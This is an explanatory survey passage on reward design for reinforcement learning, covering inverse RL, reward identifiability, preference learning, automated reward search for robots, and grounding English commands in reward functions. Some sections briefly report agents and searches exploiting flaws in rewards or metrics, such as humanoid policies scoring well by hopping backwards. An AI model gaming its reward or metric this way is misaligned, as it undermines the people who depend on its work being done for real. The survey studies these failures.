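They tested the method on a real robot, giving 25 to 30 demonstrations per task by guiding its arm. One task was to slide a plate gently into a dish rack. Their hand-written cost function had produced a fast, aggressive movement that cracked a plate. With the reward learned by the new method, the robot succeeded every time, whereas with an earlier IRL method based on sampling it never did. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup, and the robot succeeded 85% of the time with the new method and 10%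 with the earlier one. When a much simpler formula replaced the neural network, the robot never poured successfully.

The reward learned for the pouring task did not transfer well to new cup positions. Finn and colleagues reached 85% success only by rerunning the whole procedure for each new position. When they kept the learned reward and only trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34%. They suggest that on hard tasks one can keep the learned policy and discard the reward.

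### Separating the goal from the way to it

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a demonstration cannot reveal whether an IRL method has inferred the true reward or a shaped version of it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that the difference matters when the environment changes.

Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to the station and the right branch to a dead end. A shaped reward may include a bonus for turning left, because that leads to a state with high potential. If roadworks later close the left branch and open a way through on the right, the bonus will still favour turning left, whereas a reward that depends only on being at the station would continue to work.

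Their method, AIRL, therefore splits what it learns into two networks, g and h:

```
f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)
```

A classifier built from f learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner trains to make its steps look like the expert's. The h terms have the form of potential-based shaping and can absorb such shaping, so after training the designer discards h and keeps g as the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states are sufficiently connected, and the true reward depends only on the state.

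In one test, the agent learned a reward in a maze where it had to go round a wall on the left, then trained on that reward in a maze where it had to go round on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Another test used a simulated four-legged robot with two legs disabled. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59. Training on the AIRL reward made the damaged robot crawl forwards and scored 130, well short of the 316 from training on the true reward.

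Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running robot, the state-only reward scored 892, compared with 1,840 for a reward that could also depend on the action. Fu and colleagues took all the demonstrations from agents they had trained on the true reward, so these experiments tested whether AIRL could recover a reward that somebody had already written.

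### Inferred and hand-tuned rewards in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) returned to route choice with about 200 million states and 110 million training trips. Adding up all the possible routes is very slow at this scale, so their algorithm does the full calculation for only a few moves after the driver leaves the recorded route and assumes the driver takes the best route from there. Using ten moves gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than the full maximum-entropy method. They also divided the world into regions and merged road segments that offer the driver no choice. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics chip, spread across a large cluster.

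The study compares inferred rewards directly with a hand-written one, which was the predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. These are the results for driving in nine test areas:

| Reward | Routes predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
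| Learned weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| Learned neural network | 46.3% |
| Learned weight for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network and a weight for every segment | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the share of exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative gain of 15.9% over the hand-tuned reward. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, where data were available, the gain was 24.1%. The gains over the next-best IRL method were only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues counted differences as significant at p-values up to 0.122, a looser standard than the usual 0.05.

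The largest improvement in the table comes from giving every segment its own weight, which took 360 million parameters worldwide. One of these weights corrected an error in Nottingham, where the map listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Such corrections are useful in a navigation service, but each applies only to a particular road, unlike a dislike of U-turns, which can also be applied to new roads.

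Barnes and colleagues used the hand-tuned reward as the starting point for all the learned models, so learning did not replace it either. The trips also came from people using a navigation app, so some of the matches probably reflect routes the app had suggested.

In routing, learning a reward has a practical advantage over learning a policy. Google can compute the reward of each road segment once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route to any destination. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

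### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The ambiguity that Fu and colleagues dealt with is larger than shaping alone. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured it for agents that choose at random but favour better actions. Even with complete knowledge of the agent's policy π, one can pick any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

```
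reward(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(average of v over the next states)
```

produces exactly that policy. (λ measures how random the agent is.) Counting explains why. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n·k numbers. The observed probabilities supply only n·(k − 1), since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and n numbers remain free. If the reward could be any table of numbers, a map with 300,000 segments would leave 300,000 of them undetermined.

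As with shaping, the ambiguity does no harm until the environment changes. Limiting the reward to 22 features, or to the state alone, removes much of the ambiguity, but gives the right answer only if the true reward has that form.

More varied observations also help. Cao and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant. Watching the same drivers in two cities might provide the different environments, but people's discount factors are hard to change.

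*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that inconsistent drivers are more informative than perfect ones. A driver who always takes the best route shows which route is best but not by how much. If a driver instead takes two routes 72% and 27% of the time, the routes' rewards differ by about 1, provided that the driver's inconsistency follows the formula.

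### Getting the demonstrator wrong

If drivers avoid a fast bridge because they wrongly believe it is congested, a program that assumes they know the traffic will infer that they dislike the bridge. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the usual models of how people choose are wrong in most applications.

In principle, the inferred preferences can be the opposite of the driver's real ones. A driver who maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one who minimizes its negative, so the same trips fit a competent driver who wants to arrive early and one who wants to arrive late but always chooses the worst route for doing so. Preferring the simpler explanation does not settle the question, because the two are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the general conclusion in their title, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer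 the preferences of irrational agents*. Inferring preferences therefore also requires an assumption about how people fall short of what they want.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a wide class of models cannot guarantee a roughly correct reward if there is even a tiny error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the model of the environment. For example, someone might take a reward of 1 now over a larger reward ten steps later. If their discount factor is 0.9, the later reward could be as large as 2.9, but an observer who assumes 0.99 would conclude that it is at most 1.1.

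This result concerns guarantees, so it does not mean that every inferred reward is badly wrong. The Google Maps reward predicted routes better than the hand-tuned one despite any errors in its model of drivers. Researchers can also improve the model by adding known human errors to it or by learning the errors from data. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) offers another account of the taxi drivers, in which each driver chooses the best route but the observer cannot see everything that affects the choice. Maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of this account. Skalse and Abate nevertheless doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

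### When demonstrations are expensive or impossible

Taxi trips were easy to record because the drivers were working anyway, but somebody has to guide a robot's arm to give it a demonstration, and some tasks are too hard for anyone to demonstrate. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced demonstrations with judgements. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, so they only have to recognize good behaviour. A neural network learns a reward that fits these choices, using the route formula with two options. If the rewards in the clips add up to 3 and 2, the person should prefer the first clip with probability exp(3)/(exp(3) + exp(2)) = 0.73. To save the person's time, the program selects the pairs for which predictions from several copies of the network differ most. A judgement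 about a whole clip doesn't show which moment was good, and *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) reports that relying on the network's rewards for single steps severely harms learning. It updates the policy from whole segments instead. *SP3O* (2026) uses comparisons of segments to estimate differences in return and improves the policy from those estimates.

### Recovering a reward that people can read

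A designer can read Ziebart and colleagues' 22 weights and notice if one looks wrong, but can't check a neural reward this way. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer the reward from demonstrations as a short Python program. Other systems have a language model write reward code from a description of the task, but GRACE can work without a description.

The language model sees examples of the expert's behaviour and writes several candidate reward functions as programs. GRACE scores each candidate by how well it separates the expert's states from those of an agent acting at random. It then gives the language model one of the better candidates and the states that candidate scored wrongly, and the language model writes a corrected version. GRACE keeps the best candidates and repeats the process. On some tasks it also trains an agent on the best reward function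 so far and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which can expose loopholes in the reward.

In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as opening a particular door, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to learn a reward that perfectly separated expert states from other states on held-out data. An agent trained with one reward program for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained with the true reward. GAIL, an imitation method that trains a neural classifier, reached 31% even with 2,000 demonstrations per task.

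A perfect score on held-out states did not guarantee a reward an agent could learn from. On a task with two doors, agents trained on an early version of the reward got stuck, and Sapora and colleagues had to ask the language model for a version that rises steadily along the expert's path. They also built three new tasks, in case the language model had seen the public ones in its training data. On one of these, the agent succeeded 35% of the time with the GRACE reward and 79% with the true one.

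On simulated robots, GRACE needed about 2,000 calls to a language model per task. With GPT-4o writing the code, its reward led to a higher average return than AIRL's on a four-legged robot (5,707 against 4,308) but a lower one on a humanoid (5,809 against 6,512). The humanoid's state is a long list of numbers, and Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about so many at once. They consider neural networks better suited to inputs of this size and to images.

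## Searching for rewards automatically, from a gridworld to robot navigation

Demonstrations, human judgements and manual reward adjustments all take people's time. Reward search automates the trial and error of adjusting a reward. A program trains an agent on each candidate reward, scores each agent on the task metric and keeps the reward whose agent scored best.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined what such a search is looking for:

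```
best reward = the R that maximizes E[F(A(R))]
```

A(R) is everything that happens while agent A learns from reward R. F is the task metric, called fitness, and E is the average over chance and over the environments the agent might face. The agent's search for a good policy under R runs inside the program's search for a good R.

### Why the best reward can differ from the task metric

The designer could use F as the reward, and an agent with unlimited time and a complete view of its surroundings would then learn the best policy. Singh and colleagues argued that a limited agent may score higher on F if it learns from a different reward.

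Singh and colleagues tested this in Hungry Thirsty, the grid game in which only eating counts but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Each agent ran for 75,000 steps without a restart and learned by Q-learning. Its score was the number of steps on which it was sated, including the early steps before it had learned anything. Each reward function again consisted of four numbers, and they tried 3,240 combinations, each with several learning rates and rates of random exploration.

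The best reward function was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. The first two numbers are the rewards for being hungry and thirsty and for being hungry only, so a hungry agent is penalized an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty, even though the task metric ignores thirst. This probably helps because the agent's reward improves as soon as it drinks. Without the penalty, drinking has no benefit until the agent has walked back to the food and eaten, and Q-learning needs many trips to trace that benefit back to the drink.

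Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst, and scores peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but then it ate too little. Under the highest-scoring reward, an agent standing at the water loses at least 0.01 on every step, so this reward avoids the mistake that many of the experts made in the same game.

A reward that was positive when the agent was sated and 0 otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because it had no negative values. The agent's estimates started near zero, so a small negative reward for being hungry makes every action it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it explores. Booth and colleagues later used other learning algorithms in this game, and the plain task metric performed best for two of them. The best reward therefore depends on the learning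 algorithm as well as the task.

A second experiment, from Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, shows this more starkly. A simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats one, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square. The bird plans its moves with a model learned from experience, but the model is based on the false assumption that the current observation contains everything relevant. After the bird eats a worm, the model keeps predicting worms in that place.

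The search combined two terms. One paid for eating, and the other paid for novelty:

```
reward = w1·(1 if it has just eaten, else 0) + w2·(1 − 1/c)
```

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, because it usually got stuck. A bird moving at random ate 60.5. A bird with the best reward weights (0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty) ate 408.7.

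Potential-based shaping could not have produced this gain, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy according to the bird's faulty model gets stuck. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such extra rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. A designer could also have addressed the fault directly by giving the bird a memory of where it had just looked.

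In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call results like these "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources. The term means that a more helpful reward exists, though someone still has to find it.

### Searching without trying everything

Trying every combination works only for rewards made of a few numbers. With nine possible values for each number, a reward made of four numbers has 6,561 versions and one made of ten has about 3.5 billion.

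Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, used genetic programming to search for reward functions written as small programs. The computer starts with random programs, scores them, and makes the next generation by altering and recombining the better ones. The search can change the structure of a reward formula as well as its numbers. The designer supplies a task metric and the variables and operations that a program may contain. An agent still has to learn from each new program before the computer can score it.

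Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, avoid starting a new agent for each candidate. Their method adjusts the weights of a reward while a single agent is using it. The agent looks a few steps ahead with a model of its environment, scores each available action and usually takes one with a high score. Because the reward weights determine those scores, the effect of a weight on the task metric splits into two parts:

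```
effect of weight on metric = (effect of behaviour on metric) × (effect of weight on behaviour)
```

Standard methods estimate the first part from experience. The second part comes from the planner, through a calculation that closely resembles planning. After each step, the algorithm moves the weights slightly in the direction that should raise the metric.

This requires much more access to the agent than trial and error does. The algorithm must calculate how each weight affects the planner, it needs a numerical value of the metric at every step, and someone has to choose the features. The algorithm also typically finds only locally optimal weights.

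Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead the bird could plan in a version of the worm task. Birds that planned three or four steps ahead ate more with the adjustments than without them. The adjustments made no visible difference for birds that planned six steps ahead, which fits the idea that a better reward makes up for an agent's limitations.

In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh applied the gradient idea to agents that learn a neural-network policy instead of planning. A second network computes an extra reward, and the policy learns from the sum of this and the task reward. After each policy update, the algorithm changes the second network so that the same update would have produced a policy that earns more task reward. The algorithm therefore searches over network weights, which a designer cannot easily interpret. It also needs a task reward that the agent receives often enough to learn from.

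*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) addresses that last requirement with an agent that learns its own reward signal and also receives bonuses for exploration.

### A thousand agents for one robot

The largest of these early searches went back to training a new agent for every candidate reward. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018), Chiang, Faust and colleagues at Google used this search to train a wheeled robot to move through offices. The robot senses its surroundings with a laser scanner that covers 220 degrees, and its policy turns the readings directly into a forward speed and a turning speed.

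There were two tasks. In the first, the robot had to reach a point several metres away, perhaps round a corner, and the metric was whether it arrived. In the second, it had to follow a long path marked by waypoints, and the metric was the share of waypoints it reached. Chiang and colleagues wrote a list of reward terms for each task and left the weights to the search, which ran in two phases:

1. Fix the size of the neural networks. Train 100 agents with random reward weights and score each one on the task metric.
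2. Choose new weights based on the scores so far, train more agents, and continue up to 1,000 trials. Keep the weights of the agent with the best score.
3. Fix the reward and repeat the process with networks of different sizes, this time keeping the agent that earns the most reward.

They split the search because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. The split also makes the second phase rely entirely on the reward from the first, because the second phase no longer uses the task metric.

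These are the weights that the search found:

| Term | Reaching a point | Following a path |
|---|---|---|
| Each time step (a fifth of a second) | −0.446 | −0.035 |
| Each metre from the goal or next waypoint | −0.333 | −0.910 |
| Collision | −0.120 | −34.158 |
| Turning, per radian per second | −0.153 | not used |
| Space around the robot | +0.671 per metre to the nearest obstacle | −4.769 if an obstacle is within 0.53 m |
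| Reaching the goal | +16.081 | not used |

Few people would have chosen the first set, in which the penalty for a collision is about a quarter of the penalty for one time step. In the second set, it is 973 times the penalty for one time step. These numbers are the settings with which one learning algorithm, in one simulated office, produced an agent that did well on the metric. They don't measure how bad a collision is, since the robot is the same and hitting a wall is equally bad in both tasks.

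The first reward would probably also fail the kind of check that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards. Under the published formula, a robot that stands still two metres from its goal and two metres from the nearest obstacle gains about 0.23 on every step. Such spots may be rare enough in a crowded office to do no harm. But a robot retrained with the same reward in a large open hall might learn to stay where it is.

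For path following, besides the reward weights, the search set five distances and counts, including how close the robot must come to a waypoint to get credit for it (0.37 m) and how far apart the waypoints should be (1.82 m). When Chiang and colleagues tuned by hand, path following was very sensitive to these two settings. The agents learned to follow paths well only after the search included them.

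### Results in simulation and on the robot

Chiang and colleagues tested the policies in simulations of three office buildings that the robot had not seen, each 7 to 30 times the size of the training area. The hand-tuned agents used the same learning algorithm with settings that people had chosen.

| Task | Hand-tuned | Searched | Best planner without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a path | 88.3% | 98.7% | 80% |
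| Reaching a point | 86.5% | 89% | about 71% |

The paper's headline gains of 23% and 26% are relative gains over the planners in the last column. The gain over hand-tuned reinforcement learning was about 10 percentage points for following a path and 2.5 for reaching a point. Each simulated test had 100 runs, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

The robots also drove differently, which the success rates do not show. The hand-tuned robot kept switching between forward and reverse, which made it twirl along a longer route. Reversing was also risky because it could not detect obstacles behind it. The agents from the search drove smoothly forwards, although their reward had no term for reversing. They had trained only among stationary obstacles but also coped with up to 40 simulated pedestrians.

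Part of the improvement came from the networks. For path following, the best agent after the reward search still at times forgot what it had learned during training, and this stopped only after the second phase. The comparison with hand-tuned agents therefore doesn't measure the value of the reward search alone.

On a real Fetch robot, the policies completed three runs without a collision, about 240 metres in total. The robot also got through a corridor only 30 cm wider than itself in four out of four trials, and it avoided a person playing with a dog. The only failures involved things below the scanner's field of view, such as people's feet. Chiang and colleagues did not report running the hand-tuned policies on the robot, so these trials show that the policies transferred from simulation, but not that the search improved driving on the real robot.

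The search took a lot of computation. Each agent needed 5 million training steps, or about 12 hours, and training 1,000 agents took 12 days with 100 running at once. Faust and Francis (2019), in *Long-Range Robotic Navigation via Automated Reinforcement Learning*, put the total at 5 billion steps, equivalent to 32 years of driving. Chiang and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the policies are better. Faust and Francis also describe reusing the resulting agent as the local driver in a system that plans routes of up to 100 metres across whole buildings, where it replaced a hand-tuned agent and improved the results.

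### The same search on walking robots

Navigation suits reward search because a robot can try many goals, and some are close enough to reach by luck, so even a yes-or-no metric is informative. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) tests the method on simulated bodies that had to walk or stand up, tasks with no goals close enough to reach by luck.

In one task, a humanoid had to stand up from the ground. If the metric counts only agents that reach a height of about 1.4 metres, nearly all of them fail, and an agent that sits up scores the same as one that lies still. The search then has little to guide it, just as a single agent does when its reward is sparse. Faust and colleagues therefore used the height the body reached as the metric for this task, and the distance it travelled for the three walking tasks.

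The search adjusted the weights of the terms in each task's standard reward: progress, effort, a bonus for staying upright and, in three of the tasks, the force of impacts. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents. For comparison, Faust and colleagues used the same optimization software to tune the learning algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate, while keeping the standard reward. This is a stricter test than a comparison with hand tuning because it shows whether the computing time is better used on the reward.

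With SAC, a standard learning algorithm, searching for a reward gave better results on all four tasks. The margins were mostly small, but the gain was 489% on the walking humanoid, the hardest task. With PPO, another standard algorithm, reward search did better on two of the four tasks. Both kinds of search beat the hand-tuned settings.

Agents selected for a simple metric, such as distance or height, usually did about as well as agents selected for the full standard return, which somebody had to balance by hand. When the task was to make a humanoid stand up, the agent selected for height rose steadily to just above a kneeling position and stayed there, while the agent selected for the standard return did stand but kept jumping up and falling over.

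### What the result depends on

The jumping humanoid did what its metric measured. A search can exploit a flaw in the task metric just as an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, and trying more candidates gives it more chances to find one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports this problem in newer systems, where a language model proposes the candidates. On two benchmark tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's measure, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. A script that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards scored about as well. Only two people rated the policies, and both co-wrote the study, but a humanoid hopping while facing backwards is easy to recognize as a failure.

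A reward found by search is also tuned to the learning algorithm used in the search. For the two-legged walker in the study by Faust and colleagues, the search gave effort about twice the weight of speed with SAC, but only about a fifteenth of the weight of speed with PPO, although the body, the terms and the metric were the same. This doesn't prove that either reward would fail with the other algorithm, because Faust and colleagues did not swap them, and quite different weights may work about equally well. But the Hungry Thirsty rankings changed almost completely between algorithms, which suggests that anyone who changes the algorithm should be ready to search again.

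Luck also affected the navigation search, because it trained one agent per set of weights and two agents trained on the same reward can turn out very differently. The winner of 1,000 trials is therefore likely to be a good reward that also had a lucky run. This matters little if the designer only wants the winning agent, which keeps whatever it learned, but it matters more if the designer wants to reuse the reward. Training several agents per candidate would give a fairer score but multiply the computation required.

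The number of training runs required is the main reason to make better guesses about which rewards to try. The 2026 benchmark allowed 40 runs for a full search with a language model, compared with 1,000 for the robot navigation search. Later rounds in the benchmark helped less, probably because most of their changes only adjusted the weights.

In the robot task, the search could do little more than adjust the weights on terms people had chosen because they thought distance, turning and clearance might matter. It could not add a term. If office workers disliked a robot that approached them quickly from behind, no setting of the six weights would express that directly. The metric would not reflect their complaint either, because it measures only whether the robot arrives.

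## Translating English commands into rewards before large language models

Office workers could tell a robot to keep its distance if the robot could turn the sentence into a reward. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that learns to translate commands into rewards from examples of commands paired with demonstrations of someone carrying them out. Other researchers then tried neural networks that judge whether behaviour fits an instruction, or asked people to state the task in a formal language. All of these approaches worked in small, specially prepared environments.

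### Why a reward and not a list of actions

Most earlier systems translated a command directly into robot actions. Given "take the yellow chair to the red room", such a system might output five steps north and two east. That sequence fails if the floor plan or the chair's position changes.

When a robot is rewarded for having the yellow chair in the red room, a planner can work out the steps in each new house. A robot with different actions can use the same reward, because it doesn't depend on whether the robot has wheels or legs. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated transfer both to new environments and to a robot whose actions differed from those in training.

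Translating commands into rewards suits commands that describe an outcome. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017) points out that a command like "up three, down two" is awkward to express as a reward because it specifies the path rather than the destination. The paper's system therefore predicts either a reward or a sequence of actions, depending on the command.

### From a demonstration to candidate rewards

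MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014) first published the method in a technical report, *Translating English to Reward Functions*. In *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014) explain the same task model using a small simulated home with three rooms (red, green and blue), a yellow chair, a blue chair and a robot that moves objects by pushing them.

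The designer describes this home with predicates, which are functions that return true or false. The predicate blockInRoom(o, r) is true if object o is in room r, and isYellow(o) is true if the object is yellow. The designer also supplies templates for the kinds of task the robot might receive. The template for moving an object is

```
reward = 1 if blockInRoom(?o, ?r) else 0
```

where ?o stands for any movable object and ?r for any room. A second template rewards the robot for being in a room itself. With two chairs and three rooms, the first template gives six possible rewards and the second gives three, so every command in this home has nine candidate meanings.

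A demonstration helps narrow down the candidate reward functions for a command. The program finds the best policy for each candidate and calculates how probable the recorded steps would be under that policy. This is inverse reinforcement learning restricted to a short list of possible rewards. Suppose the person walks behind the yellow chair and pushes it into the red room. These steps fit a reward for having the chair in the red room better than a reward for the person being there, since someone who only wanted to enter the room would not need to go behind the chair.

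An earlier design by the same group relied more on ordinary IRL. In *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions*, Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues (2012) start with a set of predicates and use a demonstration to find a weight for each. In their example, someone pushes a star into a green room. The predicate for the star being in the room gets a weight of 1.91, touching the star gets 1.12 and the agent being in the room gets 0.80. The program keeps the predicates with the highest weights and builds a task template from them.

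### Linking words to symbols

The program now has a probability for each candidate reward but still has to learn which words refer to which part of it. MacGlashan and colleagues treat this as translation between two languages. They write each reward as a string of symbols, adding predicates that pick out the right objects. The string for the yellow chair is

```
blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room
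```

The translation model is IBM Model 2, which researchers developed around 1990 to translate between French and English. It contains the probability that each symbol produces each word, and the probability that a word in a given position comes from a symbol in a given position. To learn these probabilities, the program uses its current values to estimate which symbol produced each word in the training commands. It then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats both steps. Because the right reward is uncertain, the program weights each possible string by its probability.

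Suppose the training commands are "go to the green room" and "go to the red room". At first, "green" might come from any symbol in the string paired with its command. But "go" and the symbol for the agent being in a room appear in both examples, while "green" and the symbol for a green room appear only in the first. After a few repetitions, the probabilities shift towards the sensible pairs. In the published experiment, the symbol for an object being in a room produced "take" with a probability of 0.33, and the symbol for a bag produced "bag" with a probability of 0.32.

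The word order and the symbols matter because counting words alone can lead to the wrong task. The 2012 experiment used a simpler model, in which each reward has its own word probabilities, trained on six sentences for two tasks. Given "Go to green room", the model rated going there about 480 times as likely as taking the star there, and the agent correctly went without the star. Given "Go with the star to green", the model still rated going alone 25 times as likely. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues explain that the model gave too much weight to how often "go" occurred and didn't account for how the word was used in the sentence.

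### One command from words to reward

When a new command arrives, the program uses Bayes' rule to run the translation in reverse. The probability of a candidate reward is proportional to its probability before the command times the probability that its string would produce the command's words.

Take "take the yellow chair to the red room" in the home with two chairs. In a simplified calculation, only the words "take", "yellow", "chair" and "red" count, and each candidate has one symbol for the kind of task and one for each relevant property of its object and room. Each word is equally likely to come from any symbol in the string. A symbol produces its own word with a probability of 0.3, close to the learned values, and each of the other words with 0.01. For the correct reward, which has four symbols, each word has a probability of

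```
(0.3 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.0825
```

and all four together have 0.0825⁴ ≈ 0.000046. For the blue chair and the red room, nothing in the string matches "yellow", so one factor drops to 0.01 and the product is about 0.0000056. The program gives the two templates equal probability at the start and divides each template's share evenly among its candidates. The results are as follows:

| Candidate reward | Words without a matching symbol | Probability |
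|---|---|---|
| Yellow chair in the red room | none | 71% |
| Blue chair in the red room | yellow | 9% |
| Yellow chair in the green or the blue room | red | 9% each |
| Blue chair in the green or the blue room | yellow, red | 1% each |
| Robot in the red room | take, yellow, chair | 0.5% |
| Robot in the green or the blue room | all four | under 0.1% each |

The program picks the first candidate and fills in the template with the two objects, which the simulator calls c1 and r1:

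```
reward = 1 if blockInRoom(c1, r1) else 0
```

The episode ends when the chair is in the room. This reward is sparse, but that isn't a problem here because the program has an exact model of the home and can search for the shortest route to it. In another home with the rooms arranged differently, the command translates into the same predicates, but they refer to different objects, so the planner finds a new route.

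### How much the system learned from how little

The technical report describes tests of two language models on commands that MacGlashan and colleagues gathered in a user study. In the smaller experiment in the simulated home, one of the researchers trained the agent by rewarding or punishing it while it worked, instead of giving demonstrations. The researcher gave seven commands. Four told the agent to go to rooms of different colours, and three told it to move a blue chair, a purple bag and a yellow bag.

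They then tested the agent in a new environment with a purple chair and a blue bag, which it had never seen. It interpreted all five test commands correctly, including "take the purple chair to the green room".

Feedback can replace a demonstration because each response changes the probabilities of the candidates. In the model, this trainer responds to 30% of actions and misjudges 10% of those. A correct action therefore earns a reward with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. One reward makes each candidate under which the action was correct nine times more likely than before, relative to the others.

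A trainer's silence can also be informative. In a second run, the trainer only punished, and the model included just a 5% chance that a wrong action would go unpunished. By the model's formula, silence is then about 5.5 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one. The agent misinterpreted two of the seven training commands. It got four of the five test commands right and corrected the fifth after one punishment.

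MacGlashan and colleagues call their results preliminary. The five test commands came from a researcher who knew the system, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. The vocabulary was also tiny, with two templates and a few colours and shapes. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues later trained a parser that turns commands into rewards in a logical notation (*Learning to Parse Natural Language*). On a set of 23 behaviours, it reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

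A larger house would also require more computation, because the program makes a plan for every candidate. With ten objects and six rooms, the two templates give 66 candidates. A third template for taking one object to another would add 90 more. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that planning for every candidate becomes intractable as homes and tasks grow more complex, and suggest considering only a sample.

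### Networks that judge whether behaviour fits an instruction

A neural network that takes both the state and the instruction as input can replace hand-written predicates. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues trained such a network in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). The positive examples pair an instruction with a state that satisfies it, and the negative examples use states the agent visits while trying to follow an instruction. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the network's estimated probability that the state satisfies the instruction is above one half.

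As the agent improves, more of the states used as negative examples do satisfy the instruction, and training on them would teach the network to classify successes as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore leave the agent's highest-scoring states out of the negative examples. In a small grid world, agents trained this way learned to arrange blocks as instructed. When the environment changed, they could retrain on the learned reward without new examples. But a program generated the instructions, so the experiment avoided much of the variety of human English.

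*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) used demonstrations instead of finished states, in realistic simulated houses. It applied maximum-entropy IRL to train a network that computes a reward from the agent's view and the command. The learned rewards transferred to new tasks and houses, while a network trained to output actions directly performed poorly. This result, in a much richer visual setting, supports MacGlashan's argument for rewards. The training was less realistic, because it used an exact model of each house to calculate how an agent would behave under the current reward.

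In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) kept the ordinary task reward and used language only to add shaping rewards. They worked with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with sparse rewards in which the player climbs ladders, jumps over a skull and collects keys.

They cut recordings of people playing the game into 2,708 clips of three seconds and had online workers describe them, which gave 6,870 descriptions. A network then learned to tell a clip's own description from an unrelated one. Its input is the instruction and the share of time the agent has spent on each action so far in the episode. From the network's two outputs they calculate a potential:

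```
Φ = P(actions fit the instruction) − P(actions do not fit)
```

The extra reward is the usual potential-based shaping term, except that the potential depends on past actions instead of the state. The agent gains reward when the network assigns a higher probability to the agent following "climb down the ladder", and loses reward when that probability falls. Across 15 tasks in the game, agents with the language reward succeeded 60% more often on average than agents without it.

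That is a useful gain for a few words of advice per task, but the network captures little of what the words mean. Its input describes the agent's behavior only by how often the agent pressed each button, leaving out the screen and the order of the presses, so it cannot distinguish "go left, then jump" from "jump, then go left". The link between words and buttons also applies only to this game, whereas a robot with different controls can still use a reward for having a chair in a room.

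None of these networks needed a list of predicates, but each needed instructions paired with finished states, demonstrations or clips. The network could then generalize to combinations resembling those pairs, but there was no reason to expect a sensible score for an object or verb that never appeared in them.

### Compiling a reward from a formula

Other researchers kept the symbols and gave up on learning what English means. A person writes the task in a formal language, and a program turns the formula into a reward. The language is often linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The task of fetching coffee and then going to the office becomes

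```
eventually (coffee and eventually office)
```

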